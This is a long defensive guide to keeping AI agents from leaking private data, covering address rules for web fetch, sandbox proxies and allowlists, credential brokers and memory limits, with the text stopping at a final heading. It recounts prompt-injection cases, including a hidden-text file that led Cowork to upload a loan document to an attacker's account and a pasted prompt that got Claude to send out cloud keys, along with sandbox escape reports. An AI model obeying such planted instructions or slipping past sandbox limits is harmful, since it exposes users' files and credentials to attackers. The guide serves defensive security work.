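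A cap on how many addresses the agent may open is most useful when an attacker can't supply the addresses. Suppose a user types the address of one article, and the tool accepts only addresses from the user's messages and opens at most one per turn. By the time the agent reads any hostile text in the article, it has used its one fetch for that turn. In a later turn it could open the same page again, which might reveal something to the site's owner, but it could not open any other address that the page supplied. This protection fails if the application pastes emails or documents into the user's messages, because the tool would then accept the links in them.

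### Choosing a rule for the medical-notes assistant

For appointment checks, the woman can list her clinic's site and leave every other site blocked. She should first find out whether the site redirects visitors elsewhere, and whether its booking page is on another company's site, which would need its own entry. When she has found an article herself, it is safer to have the agent accept only addresses that she types, and this adds little work for her.

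Open-ended research is harder to allow for. A public-address check would let the assistant visit many sites without asking her about each one, but a hostile site could still learn something from which public pages the assistant opened. Her name, city and diagnosis are all short enough to leak that way, so she should keep the medical file and her memories out of those conversations.

Whichever rule she uses applies only to web fetch. Mail, link previews and any code that the assistant runs need limits of their own.

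| Rule | What it blocks | What it still permits | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed domains only | Direct requests to any other site | Any address on a listed site, and redirects if the software checks only the first domain | No coverage outside the list, and regular upkeep |
| Addresses that an independent crawler has seen | Automatic requests to new addresses that contain private data | A choice among public addresses, and any address the user approves after a warning | Warnings for private links and very new pages |
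| Addresses in the conversation, including links in fetched pages | Addresses that the model composes itself | A choice among links that a hostile page, email or document supplies | Only a small loss of coverage, because the agent can still follow links |
| Addresses in the conversation, excluding links in fetched pages | The route used in The Memory Heist | A choice among search results, and links from the application's other tools unless the developer excludes them | The agent can't go straight from an article to its sources |
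| Addresses the user typed, with one fetch per turn | Addresses supplied by pages, searches or tools | Return visits in later turns, and strangers' links if the application pastes them into her messages | The user has to find and enter each address |

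## Letting code reach only approved services

The rules for web fetch do not limit requests that an agent makes by running code. Suppose the woman's clinic employs a developer who uses a coding agent to maintain its booking site. The agent has to download packages (ready-made software that the site depends on) and exchange code with a repository on GitHub. It also queries a test copy of the booking database, which holds real patients' names and the reasons for their visits. Strangers can get text to this agent through a package's documentation or a bug report.

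Blocking all outbound network access would stop most of this work, so the developer needs a way to let the code contact a few services and no others.

### How a proxy checks each destination

The usual method is to run the code in a sandbox whose only network connection is to a proxy, a program that forwards requests for other programs. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes this setup in Claude Code.

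1. The agent runs a command, such as one that installs a package.
2. The operating system prevents the command from contacting the internet directly. It can reach only the proxy, which runs outside the sandbox.
3. The proxy compares the requested domain with the approved list.
4. If the domain is on the list, the proxy forwards the request. If not, it asks the user, or simply refuses if an administrator has chosen that setting.

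The same limits apply to every program the command starts, so a hostile script inside a package also has to go through the proxy.

This works only if code can't bypass the proxy. In April 2026 the security company Pluto Security tried to bypass it in Claude Managed Agents, which runs developers' agents in sandboxes on Anthropic's servers. When the researchers removed the proxy settings, the sandbox could no longer look up site names, and a firewall blocked direct connections to IP addresses. The name lookups that carried data out of ChatGPT's sandbox would therefore have failed here.

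Proxies also differ in how much of a request they can read. Claude Code's built-in proxy reads the name of the site but not the encrypted contents. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* warns that code might exploit this through domain fronting, in which a program gives the proxy an approved name while the encrypted request asks for a different site at the same hosting company. A proxy that decrypts traffic can catch the mismatch and tell downloads from uploads, but whoever runs it can read everything the code sends, including passwords. Anthropic's proxy for Managed Agents decrypts traffic, according to Pluto Security.

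### Why file limits and network limits need each other

Anthropic argues that a sandbox needs to limit both file and network access. A misled agent with unrestricted network access can send out any file it can read. If only its network access is limited, it can still alter a system file or start-up script so that a program outside the sandbox makes the network request for it.

The default file limits in Claude Code's sandbox mostly protect against the second danger. Commands can change files only in the project folder, but they can read almost the whole computer. If the developer keeps exported patient lists in another folder, the agent can read them and send them to any approved service that will accept them. With a few lines in the settings, he can block reading of his home folder except for the project.

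Claude Cowork has a stricter design, described in Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026). Code runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, and can access only Claude's settings folder and the folders the user has connected. Users can make a connected folder read-only. However, OECD's *Claude Cowork AI Escapes Sandbox, Exposes Sensitive Mac Files* (2026) records a July report that Cowork could escape its sandbox on Macs and reach private files, a problem Anthropic has since addressed.

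Some parts of an agent also run outside its sandbox. In Claude Code, the sandbox covers commands but not the built-in file tools or the connectors to other services, which have their own permissions. Commands can sometimes run outside the sandbox too. If the sandbox can't start, perhaps because the computer lacks a required program, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without it. If a command fails because of the sandbox, Claude may ask the user for permission to run it outside. An administrator can turn off both behaviours.

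Permission requests are a weak safeguard because people grant nearly all of them. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved roughly 93 per cent. In the company's internal use, the sandbox reduced requests by 84 per cent, because commands that stay within its limits need no approval. The remaining requests deserve more attention, because approving a new domain can permanently add it to the list of approved domains.

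The limits also have to be in place before the agent reads anything from a stranger. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, researchers reported three flaws in which Claude Code processed a project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the folder. In the simplest case, a developer who opened a stranger's project to review it would have run the stranger's code immediately. Anthropic fixed all three by delaying the processing of settings until the user agrees.

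### What current products allow by default

Two products with similar sandboxes can start with very different network access.

| Product | Network access for code by default |
|---|---|
| Claude Code on the user's computer, sandbox on | None, until the user approves a domain |
| Claude Code in the cloud | Package registries and other domains on Anthropic's list |
| Codex on the user's computer | None |
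| Codex in the cloud | Full access during setup, then none while the agent works |
| Claude Managed Agents, set up through the programming interface | Any site except those on a safety blocklist |
| Claude Managed Agents, set up through Claude Studio | Limited |

Codex has the strictest defaults in the table. Its cloud version installs packages with internet access, then goes offline before the agent starts work. If the clinic's developer knows in advance which packages the site needs, his agent may never need a package registry while it can access patient data.

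Codex is easier to misconfigure once a developer turns network access on. On the user's own computer, one setting gives commands network access and another applies the domain rules. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains how they combine:

- With network access off, the domain rules do nothing.
- With network access on and the domain rules off, code can contact any site directly.
- With both on, code can contact only the domains that the rules allow.

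A developer who turns on network access to fix a failed installation gets an unrestricted connection unless they also turn on the rules that limit it to listed domains. If the rules are on and no domains are listed, code can't contact any outside site.

The proxy also blocks addresses on private networks by default, so if the clinic's test database is on its internal network, adding its name to the list won't be enough. The developer has to list its exact numerical address or allow private addresses more generally. OpenAI's *Permissions*, which covers a newer way of configuring these limits, adds that connectors have separate controls and that domain rules can't determine whether an approved destination is trustworthy.

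OpenAI's *Agent internet access* offers a ready-made list for the cloud version of about 70 domains that developers commonly need. The list saves a lot of trial and error, but it includes GitHub, google.com and microsoft.com, which do far more than distribute packages. Developers can also limit code to request methods meant for retrieving data, which blocks ordinary uploads.

OpenAI's rules for its own staff are much shorter. A sample published in May (OpenAI, 2026) approves only Microsoft's login page and OpenAI's own domains, blocks the text-sharing site Pastebin, and limits web search to cached results. Codex has to ask before contacting an unfamiliar domain. Even this short list needs checking, because "OpenAI's own domains" includes the API that all of OpenAI's customers use, and Anthropic had already learned how such an entry can fail.

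### How files left Cowork through an approved domain

Cowork's network rules blocked almost every site but allowed `api.anthropic.com`, because the product can't work without contacting Anthropic's models. Other customers' software uses the same address, and the API there can also store files in a customer's account.

In January 2026, two days after Cowork's release, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed how an attacker could use that function. The user had connected a folder of confidential property documents. He uploaded a Word file that looked like a set of saved instructions for analysing property, and asked Cowork to use it. Hidden text in the file contained a key to the attacker's Anthropic account and instructions to upload one of the user's documents with it. Cowork uploaded a loan estimate containing financial figures and parts of social security numbers, without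 asking for approval at any point. The attacker could then open the document in his account.

The main demonstration used Claude Haiku, a smaller model. In a different scenario, with instructions hidden in a technical guide, PromptArmor also got Opus 4.5, which resists injections better, to upload customer records. The company gave no success rates, so the two tests show only that data could be sent out this way and that a stronger model did not reliably prevent it.

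Johann Rehberger had reported the same weakness in Claude's chat product before Cowork existed. PromptArmor says Anthropic acknowledged his report but did not fix the problem. After the Cowork demonstration, Anthropic promised changes to the virtual machine, according to TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*.

Anthropic's May article describes the fix. A second proxy, inside the virtual machine, now intercepts everything that code sends to `api.anthropic.com`. It forwards only requests that carry the temporary token Cowork issued for that session, so it blocks requests that use an attacker's key. It also blocks request settings that could make Anthropic's servers fetch something for the code, which would have been another relay like those in the attacks on Microsoft's Copilot.

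The check has to happen inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from any other customer's. This is probably a weakness, since an attacker who gained full control of the virtual machine might be able to disable a proxy running there. But that would take a second flaw, whereas the original attack needed none because the sandbox correctly enforced rules that allowed the upload.

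Anthropic now considers each entry on the list a "capability grant", where it had previously thought of the list as a filter on destinations, because approving a domain gives code access to every function available there. The same reasoning applies to any service that accepts uploads or posts from anyone with an account. Data can leak through such a service if an attacker can have an account there and the agent can send data to it.

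Such a leak is also hard to detect afterwards, because the records show an authorised request to an approved service. Cowork's virtual machine also hid the agent's activity from the security software that companies run on employees' computers. Anthropic lets administrators export event logs but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

### Pluto Security's extra hosts

Operators can judge only the allowlist entries they know about. In April 2026, Pluto Security examined Claude Managed Agents during its public test period, using a sandbox with limited networking and a single approved host, `api.github.com`. Inside the sandbox, the researchers found the signed token that code presents to the proxy. The token contained a list of the hosts the proxy would accept, and that list had seven entries.

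| Host that Pluto Security had not approved | Likely purpose, according to the firm |
|---|---|
| `api.anthropic.com` | Contact with Anthropic's programming interface |
| `api-staging.anthropic.com` | A test version of the same interface |
| `artifactory.infra.ant.dev` | Anthropic's internal store of software packages |
| `sentry.io` | Error reports |
| `statsig.com` | Switching product features on and off |
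| `statsig.anthropic.com` | The same, at an Anthropic address |

The six extra hosts did not appear in the settings that Anthropic's interface returned. Pluto Security accepted that a sandbox needs some contact with its provider, but found it unusual to include the test server. In its later guide to securing Managed Agents, Pluto Security described the additional access as expected and advised customers to account for it in their security reviews.

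The firm said it had disclosed its findings to Anthropic, but it did not publish a reply from the company. It reported that the list was incomplete, but it did not report a leak through any of these hosts. Still, the list included the domain through which files had left Cowork three months earlier, and Pluto Security did not report whether an outsider's key would have worked there.

Any program in the sandbox could read the token, so a misled agent could find out which hosts it could reach. Pluto Security suggested replacing the token with one that reveals nothing about the rules. The proxy rejected the token when the researchers tried it from another sandbox.

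Anthropic's current documentation, *Cloud environment setup*, states that limited networking allows no hosts unless the developer adds some, and it does not mention the six hosts. Either Anthropic has removed them or the documentation omits them. An operator can check by having code in the sandbox send a harmless request to each one. If the rules don't allow a host, the refusal includes its name.

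Two documented settings can widen the list much further. Allowing package managers adds 36 hosts, a set that Anthropic can change. Eight of them are for sharing code, including GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket. Allowing connectors adds the address of every connected service. The developer's own list also covers web fetch, so if the developer adds a site for the agent to read, code in the sandbox can send data there too.

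Most customers face a simpler risk from the defaults. Anthropic's *Cloud sandbox reference* confirms that sandboxes created through the API still start with unrestricted networking, and the agent's built-in tools run without approval unless the developer changes that. Pluto Security considers limited networking the most valuable single change a customer can make. This seems right, since six unexpected hosts add little risk when code can already contact almost the entire internet.

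A company can also run the sandbox on its own servers, an option that Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* announced in May 2026. The clinic could then keep its test database within its own network and would write the network rules itself. Those rules would not cover web fetch, which would still run on Anthropic's servers and need its own list.

### Questions to ask of each entry

To judge whether an allowlist entry is safe, an operator needs to know not just the domain but also who can read what the code sends there, whose account the code can use, and which operations the proxy permits. In the Cowork attack, the destination belonged to a trusted company, but the upload went to the attacker's account.

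The first question is who besides the service can read what the code sends. GitHub's staff are unlikely to steal the clinic's data, but anyone on the internet can read a public project or comment. Access can also change later, for example when a private project becomes public.

The second question is easy to get wrong, because giving the agent only the clinic's account does not prevent it from using another. An attacker can supply a key in the hostile text, as PromptArmor did. Keeping the clinic's keys outside the sandbox doesn't help either, because the attack uses the attacker's key. The proxy has to reject requests made with any account except the clinic's.

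Operations are often the easiest thing to restrict, provided the proxy can see them. The cloud version of Claude Code sends all its GitHub traffic through a dedicated proxy, which checks the repository and the branch (a separate line of changes within a project) before adding the real login details. Anthropic lets the agent send changes only to the branch it is working on. If a hostile instruction told the agent to copy the clinic's files into a stranger's repository, the proxy would block the transfer, even though GitHub is an approved service.

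An operator who can't answer one of these questions should assume the worst answer. The entry may still be worth keeping, but the operator should then give the agent only data that could be published without serious harm.

### A sample list for the clinic's developer

Suppose the developer's first list has six entries. The fourth column shows what he should permit, and the last shows how much risk remains if he does.

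| Entry | Who could read what the code sends | Whose account the code could use | What to permit | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `registry.npmjs.org`, for packages | Anyone, if the code publishes a package | Anyone's, for publishing | Downloads only | Low |
| `github.com`, for the site's code | Anyone, in public projects and comments | Anyone's | The clinic's repository and one branch | Moderate |
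| `api.anthropic.com`, for the model | Whoever owns the account used | Anyone's | Requests with the session's own token | Low |
| Test booking database | Clinic staff, and anyone the system emails | The clinic's test account | Test bookings, with email turned off | Low |
| An error-reporting service | Whoever owns the account used | Any customer's | Nothing from the sandbox | None once removed |
| Every site on a cloud host, through a wildcard | The owner of each site | Any customer's | The clinic's own site, by its exact name | Depends on who can read that site |

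A proxy that checks only domain names can't enforce most of the fourth column. With such a proxy, the first three entries would all be risky, because each of those services accepts data from anyone with an account. The developer would need a proxy that decrypts traffic, or a product with specific checks for the services he uses.

Limiting the package registry to downloads prevents the code from publishing patient data as a package. The code could still put data into the address of a download request, as with web fetch, but normally only the registry's operator would see it, which is a much smaller exposure than a public package. A private copy of the packages on the clinic's network would remove even this exposure, as long as the sandbox can't write to it. If it can, data could still leak through the copy, much as Check Point used a package service to pass data between ChatGPT accounts.

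GitHub remains the most troublesome entry that the developer can't drop. If the agent can access only one branch of one repository, it can't post to a stranger's project, but it can still put patient data in the clinic's own code. Outside contractors may have access to that code, and part of it eventually goes onto a public website, so someone has to review the changes before they go live. The restriction also prevents the agent from fetching software that exists only in other people's GitHub projects.

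Even though the database belongs to the clinic, the agent could use it to email a stranger if the booking system sends a confirmation to whatever address a booking contains. The developer should turn off outgoing mail in the test system. He should also check whether the agent could send data out through any other internal service that sends messages or publishes pages.

Error reports often contain whatever data a program was handling when it failed, and the service is built to accept them from outside. If the clinic needs reports from its live site, the site can send them directly, so the agent's sandbox doesn't need access to the service. The wildcard is worse because it also allows access to any site that a stranger sets up on the same cloud host.

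The developer can also reduce the risk without changing the list by filling the test database with invented patients. The agent could still do the same work on the booking site, and a mistake in the network rules would then expose some of the clinic's code but not any real patient's medical history.

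## Protecting credentials and finding what is still exposed

Even the services on a well-chosen list usually require a key. The clinic's coding agent needs one for GitHub and another for the test booking database, and the woman's assistant needs one for her mail. A stolen key can do more harm than a single leaked file, because whoever holds it can use it from any computer, beyond the reach of the sandbox's network rules, until someone cancels it.

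### Twenty-four leaks in 25 runs

Relying on the model to keep keys secret can fail badly if the agent can read them. In an internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026, a researcher playing the attacker emailed an employee what looked like a colleague's request for help, with a prompt ready to paste into Claude Code. The prompt included an instruction, placed among routine set-up steps, to read the employee's keys for Amazon's cloud service and send them to an outside server. The employee ran the prompt. Claude sent out the keys in 24 of 25 repeated runs.

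Every run used the same prompt, so the 96 per cent applies to that prompt, not to Claude's behaviour in general. More importantly, the instruction came from the user, and training against prompt injection teaches a model to give a user's words more authority than a web page's. Anthropic's classifiers had nothing unusual to detect, and the company thinks a human contractor would have followed the same script. Even a model that ignored every hostile web page might therefore have sent out the keys.

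Anthropic concluded that only limits outside the model could have stopped this leak, either by blocking the request to the outside server or by keeping the key file out of Claude's reach. Keeping the file out of reach protects the keys better, because an agent can't leak a key it never had. A network rule has to cover every route, and the upload from Cowork through Anthropic's own domain showed how easily one can be missed.

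### How a credential broker works

The agent still has to use the services that the keys unlock, so a credential broker keeps the real key outside the sandbox and adds it to approved requests. Suppose the clinic's agent needs to send a code change to GitHub.

1. The developer stores the GitHub key in the broker and lists the addresses that may receive it. The sandbox contains only a meaningless placeholder.
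2. The agent sends its request with the placeholder where the key would normally go.
3. The broker compares the destination with the developer's list. Some brokers also check what the request would do.
4. If the request passes, the broker puts in the real key and forwards it to GitHub.
5. GitHub replies, and the broker returns the reply to the agent.

If a hostile page tells the agent to send its GitHub key to a stranger, the agent can send only the placeholder. The developer can also replace the key in one place without changing anything in the sandbox.

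Encryption complicates the fourth step, because a broker can't add a key to a request it can't read. Anthropic describes two solutions in its guide to deploying agents securely. The broker can decrypt each request, insert the key and encrypt it again, which requires the sandbox to trust the broker's certificate. Or the developer can give the agent a tool that runs outside the sandbox and contacts the service on the agent's behalf. This needs no decryption, but someone has to provide a tool for each service.

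### Four designs compared

Anthropic's version for Claude Managed Agents stores keys in a "vault", normally one for each end user. According to Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults*, the developer can limit each key to named hosts and choose which part of a request may contain it. Most services expect a key in the headers, which carry technical details. The body carries the content, which the agent often assembles from whatever text it is working with. By default, the vault replaces placeholders with real keys in both parts. If a placeholder ended up in the text of a GitHub comment, the comment could be sent with the real key in it, so it is safer to allow keys only in the headers.

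Pluto Security called the vaults the platform's strongest security property, but one of their two important gaps is that the placeholder method works only for programs that send the key unchanged. Amazon's cloud service requires the program to calculate a signature from the key, and a signature calculated from a placeholder is invalid. The keys in Anthropic's February exercise were for Amazon's cloud, so protecting keys like them would probably require a separate tool that signs requests outside the sandbox.

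The vault also doesn't hide credentials that arrive in replies, because it replaces placeholders only in outgoing requests. Some programs log in with a long-lived key and receive a temporary session token, which then works as a key. That token reaches the sandbox in readable form. Anthropic advises developers to complete the login themselves and store the resulting token in the vault.

Docker, whose software runs programs in isolated environments, offers sandboxes for agents on a developer's computer. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a proxy outside the sandbox that takes keys from the computer's password store and writes them into encrypted requests. When a developer installs a third-party package that needs a key, Docker prompts them to approve the key and the domains that can receive it.

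Docker's proxy also searches each reply for keys that the developer has set up individually, since a service might repeat a key in an error message. It masks exact copies and several altered forms. Docker warns that this can't guarantee secrecy, because a service could, for example, split the key across separate fields.

In Cloudflare's sandboxes, the developer writes a short program, called an outbound handler, that runs outside the sandbox and processes its outgoing requests. Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026) explains that a handler can use a different key for each sandbox and that developers can change the rules while the agent runs. The clinic's developer could allow package downloads during installation, then block all web requests before the agent reads anything else.

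Cloudflare wanted developers to be able to set finer limits than the outside service offers. If a service issues only keys with full access, the handler can check each request and block dangerous operations, but the developer has to write those checks. Cloudflare's own short example includes no such checks and adds the key to every request to GitHub.

*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026), a research design, goes further in controlling operations. Its broker issues permission for one kind of request. The permission works only in the current session, expires after a set time and covers a limited number of uses. Before adding the key, the broker checks the request's method, host, path and size, and whether its body has the expected structure. The broker also runs commands on remote computers itself, using approved templates, and verifies each computer's identity.

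In tests where a prompt tried to make the agent reveal a key for a web service, CapSeal never leaked the key, while two systems that gave the agent the key directly leaked it in every trial. The broker added about 0.15 milliseconds to a typical web request, which no user would notice.

They also tested whether a prompt could make the agent use a key outside its permitted scope. This did not happen in any trial of the three systems, two of which had no broker. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that CapSeal's detailed checks reduce misuse, though it does support the claim that CapSeal protects keys from theft.

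| Design | What the agent has | What the operator can restrict | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Managed Agents | A placeholder | Hosts, and headers or body | Session tokens come back in readable form, and keys used for signing don't work |
| Docker | A placeholder | Domains, and headers for some keys | Masking can miss a key that a service sends back |
| Cloudflare | Nothing | Anything the developer can program | The limits are only as good as the developer's code |
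| CapSeal | A temporary permission | Method, host, path, size and structure | It is a prototype, and its tests could not show less misuse |

For most operators, a product that limits each key to named hosts and headers is a sensible minimum. The finer controls matter most for keys that can send, publish or delete something.

### Misusing a key without seeing it

A broker prevents an agent from revealing a key, but the agent can still use the key for anything the broker permits. For example, Docker keeps a developer's private keys for SSH, a common way to log in to remote computers, outside its sandboxes. But Docker's *Isolation layers* explains that, by default, any process inside a sandbox can use a helper program to log in or sign data with those keys. A hostile script could therefore log in to one of the clinic's servers without having a copy of the key, if the network rules allow the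 connection.

Jin and colleagues rejected this arrangement for CapSeal because they thought misuse of such a helper would be hard to limit. Docker users who don't need SSH can turn the forwarding off.

The woman's assistant has the same problem with mail. If a broker holds her mail key and a hostile message leads the assistant to email her medical notes to a stranger, the request goes to her real mail service. That service is on the approved list, so the broker adds the key and the service sends the email. This is another case of Hardy's confused deputy, because the broker can't distinguish a request she made from one the hostile message caused.

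To stop this, the limits have to cover operations as well as destinations. The broker could let the assistant read mail and save drafts but refuse to send anything. If she wants the assistant to write to her clinic without asking her, the broker could allow sending to that one recipient. It would then have to check the recipient field of each message.

Misuse of a key through a broker is still better than theft of the key, because the misuse can happen only while the agent is running, the broker can record each request, and the operator can withdraw the permission without having to find out who has a copy. These controls can't retrieve a medical file that the assistant has already emailed.

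### Copies that the broker does not hold

People leave copies of keys in many places, and a broker protects only the copy it stores. Anthropic lists common locations in a developer's files, including project settings, saved Git passwords, cloud login files and package registry tokens. Making a folder read-only doesn't help, because the agent can still read the keys in it. Docker's "clone mode" protects a project by giving the agent its own copy to work on, but the agent can still read the original files, including settings files the developer left out of the shared code.

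Agents also create new copies of credentials during ordinary work. In *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested OpenClaw and two stricter versions of it, NemoClaw and SeClaw, with five models. They planted fake credentials and searched for them in replies, messages, memories and logs.

In 20 of the 406 tasks, the user asked for help with a problem such as a faulty connection and told the agent to save its main findings. The agent could save a password to memory along with the findings, then reveal it without any attacker when asked an innocent question, such as what they had found last time. In ten other tasks, the software hid keys on the user's screen but recorded them in full in the agent's log file, so a later request to review the log could reveal them.

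The paper groups the 20 memory tasks with 40 others in which someone had tampered with the agent's memory or settings. Failure rates for the whole group ranged from 10 per cent, for Claude Opus 4.6 on OpenClaw, to 80 per cent, for GPT-5.1-Codex on NemoClaw. This range suggests that the choice of model matters a great deal when the platform has few protections. The figures don't measure how often an agent saves a password by accident, and newer models may do better.

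SeClaw's audit of the agent's memory lowered the failure rate by only about one percentage point on the tasks it was meant to cover. This may be partly because such an audit looks for tampering, and saving a password at the user's request is not tampering. None of the three platforms had a credential vault. Niu and colleagues expect one to help with nine of their ten categories of outgoing leak, all except the log. They based this on how the attacks work and did not test a vault.

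Downloaded skills, which can include code, can also leave copies of credentials exposed. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, examined a random sample of 17,022 skills from a public marketplace. They found credential leaks in 520, or 3.1 per cent. Of these, 83 were malicious, and the other 437 leaked credentials through careless programming.

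Leftover debugging messages accounted for 1,007 of the 1,371 accidental problems. Programmers often print a value to check that their code works. In ordinary software, usually only the person at the computer sees it, but agent software adds printed output to the model's context. If that output includes a key, a misled agent can repeat the key without opening the file that contains it.

A broker would make many of these messages harmless, because the skill would print the placeholder. But one skill the researchers examined printed the Google login tokens it had just received, and a broker that changes only outgoing requests would leave such tokens readable. A broker also doesn't protect keys that programmers write directly into a skill's code. Many programmers removed these keys after the researchers warned them, but the keys remained in more than 50 copies that other people had made of the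 projects.

Deleting a leaked key from a file is not enough, because copies may remain in notes, logs or other people's projects. When an operator moves a key into a broker, the safest course is to cancel the old key and put a new one in the broker, so that any forgotten copies stop working.

### Why notes remain exposed

Neither of these methods works for notes. The woman's assistant can send mail without seeing the mail key, but it can't explain her test results if a placeholder hides them. She also can't replace a leaked diagnosis as she could a leaked key, and she would have to move to change her home address.

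The Memory Heist obtained personal details without a password. GPT-4o was cautious when a page mentioned a credential, but it may not be as cautious about a medical diagnosis.

An agent's memory can carry private material from one task into another. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) includes a constructed test case in which an agent stores a company's confidential revenue forecast from a document, then includes it in an operations report the user requests three days later. A filter that searched the report for keys or passwords would miss the forecast. Because the case is constructed, it doesn't show how often such leaks happen.

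The danger grows when several people use the same memory. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) warns that agents can save private details by accident and later reveal them to someone who shouldn't see them. For example, if a clinic's staff shared an assistant and its memory, a receptionist who asked about Tuesday's appointments might be told something a patient had said to the doctor.

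Stored text can also contain instructions, as in the ZombieAgent attack. *PerMIT* (2026) cites a delayed version called Trojan Hippo, in which a single untrusted tool result plants an instruction that takes effect only in a later session. By then the agent may be reading only harmless pages, so checking those pages would miss the cause. Anthropic expects this problem to grow as agents keep more material between sessions, because an agent rereads any malicious instruction in its memory or project files each time it starts.

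After the February exercise, staff at Anthropic shared the successful prompt on Slack to discuss it. Someone then pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack, so the team added a canary to the conversation to detect whether an agent picked up the text. Operators should store records of attacks where no agent can read them.

### Ways to reduce what can leak

The agent has to read some notes, but an operator can reduce the damage by limiting which notes it has and how long it has them. Each method has drawbacks, and researchers have measured few of them.

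The most direct way to keep an agent from leaking private notes is to load fewer of them. An assistant looking for a free afternoon for a dentist appointment doesn't need the user's medical diagnosis. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test in which Goel and colleagues used a policy to limit what an agent recalled. The agent leaked less, but it also supplied less of the information it was allowed to share. Tests of such policies therefore need to count missing answers as well as leaks, because an agent that recalled nothing would leak nothing from its notes.

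For tasks that involve the web, turning memory off completely is simpler and more reliable than asking the model to choose. If the setting covers both reading and saving, existing memories stay out of the context while the agent reads a stranger's page, and the page can't plant an instruction for a later conversation. Lockdown Mode leaves memory on, so ChatGPT users have to turn it off separately. The drawback is that the woman would have to restate any facts the task needs. Turning memory off also doesn't disconnect her medical file or mailbox.

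Redaction, which means removing sensitive details before the agent sees a document, works best on details that don't affect the answer. An agent can explain a blood test without knowing the patient's name, address or patient number, and the results would be much less useful to a thief without them. But if the agent's saved memories still contain the patient's name and employer, a prompt injection can make it send those along with the anonymous results. Redaction therefore has to cover every source the agent can read during the task.

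Automatic redaction is less reliable for medical facts than for keys, because there is no exact text to search for and a list of medicines can reveal an illness without naming it. Removing too much can also be dangerous. If a user deletes a medicine from the file and then asks about side effects, the assistant may miss an important drug interaction.

Deleting an assistant's memories sooner reduces the number of conversations in which they can leak. If the assistant loads a memory into every conversation and the user talks to it at a steady rate, keeping the memory for a year exposes it in about twelve times as many conversations as keeping it for a month. Deletion can't recover anything that has already leaked, and the user loses the convenience of an assistant that remembers their history.

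Transcripts and logs need time limits too, since they often contain the same material as the notes. Anthropic keeps Managed Agents transcripts until the developer deletes them. It also lists the product as not eligible for use under HIPAA, the American health privacy law, so an American clinic should keep patients' records out of it even if a vault protects every key. Deleting all logs immediately would make a leak hard to investigate, so a reasonable compromise is to keep times and destinations longer than message contents.

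Of these remedies, only narrower account permissions also limit the misuse of a hidden key. The woman could let the assistant read mail but not send it, or set up a second mailbox and forward only the messages the assistant needs. A second mailbox takes some effort, but it keeps years of old correspondence out of the assistant's reach. With read-only permission, a prompt injection could still make the assistant send out the contents of her mail through web fetch.

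Of these methods, narrower permissions and turning memory off are the ones to try first, because ordinary software can enforce both. Redaction and selective recall work better as additions, because they depend on a person or model correctly judging what is sensitive.

### The medical-notes assistant with a brokered mail key

Suppose the woman wants help with her mail again. She creates a new mail key and stores it in a broker, which lets the assistant read her mail and calendar and send messages and invitations. The assistant can read her medical folder but not change or share it. Outside images and link previews are off, and the assistant still has no tool for running code. Its web fetch tool can open any site.

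| What the assistant can use | Ways out with web fetch on | Ways out with web fetch off | What would reduce the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail key | None, though a misled assistant can send mail with it | The same | Permission to read mail but not send it |
| Current conversation | Web addresses, mail and invitations | Mail and invitations | Leaving out details that the task doesn't need |
| Memories: name, city, employer | Web addresses, mail and invitations | Mail and invitations | Turning memory off for web tasks |
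| Medical file | Web addresses, mail and invitations | Mail and invitations | Uploading only the relevant pages, without her name |
| Mailbox | Web addresses, mail and invitations | Mail and invitations | A second mailbox with only the messages it needs |
| Calendar | Web addresses, mail and invitations | Mail and invitations | Removing access when the task doesn't need it |
| Passwords in old messages | Web addresses, mail and invitations | Mail and invitations | Changing the passwords and deleting the messages |

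The broker prevents only the mail key from leaking. If web fetch is on, a hostile page could still make the agent send out her diagnosis in a web address, even if she has blocked outgoing mail.

Turning off web fetch closes that route and stops the assistant from opening hostile pages. But strangers can still send her email, and a hostile message could lead the assistant to attach the medical file to a reply. She also needs to block the assistant from sending email and invitations, either in the broker, if it checks operations, or by choosing a narrower permission in her mail account.

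With web fetch, sending and invitations all off, the assistant can't automatically send data out through any channel in her inventory. It can still read a letter from the clinic, compare it with her notes and draft a reply for her to send herself. She should check the recipient and the draft before sending, because a hostile message may have influenced either. She should also avoid clicking unfamiliar links in the assistant's answers.

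The broker is still useful even when its key can only read mail. If the assistant held the key and an undiscovered flaw leaked it, a thief could read the user's whole mailbox, including new login codes, until she noticed and cancelled the key. With the key in the broker, the same flaw could expose only what the assistant could access while it was running.

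## Keeping web reading apart from private data

Some questions need both the open web and the medical file. Suppose the woman hears about a new treatment and wants to know whether it suits her. The assistant needs web fetch to look the treatment up, but if it also has her file, a hostile page could make it send out her diagnosis. She can split the task between two sessions, using one with web fetch but without her file to look up the treatment, and another with her file but without web fetch to compare the findings with it.

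### Two sessions

A user who wants to check a medical treatment against her own records can use two separate sessions. The first can open web pages but holds no memories, files or connected accounts. She asks it to summarise the treatment and say who should avoid it. The second holds her medical file and has no way to send anything out. She pastes in the summary and asks whether anything in her file conflicts with it.

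A hostile page can still mislead the first session, but that session can leak only her question. The page might also plant an instruction in the summary. The second session could follow it and retrieve her diagnosis, but would have no tool for sending the diagnosis anywhere.

This works only if text moves in one direction, from the web session to the one with her private data. The second session may suggest a further search, and a misled model could put her diagnosis in the search terms. If she pasted those terms into the web session, she would leak the diagnosis herself. She should write every question for the web session in her own words.

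Saved memories can link a new chat to earlier ones, carrying a user's details into the web session and a planted instruction into the session with private notes. Some agents don't separate the two. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, examined OpenClaw and three similar agents and found that all four put trusted and untrusted text into one shared context.

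### Meta's Rule of Two

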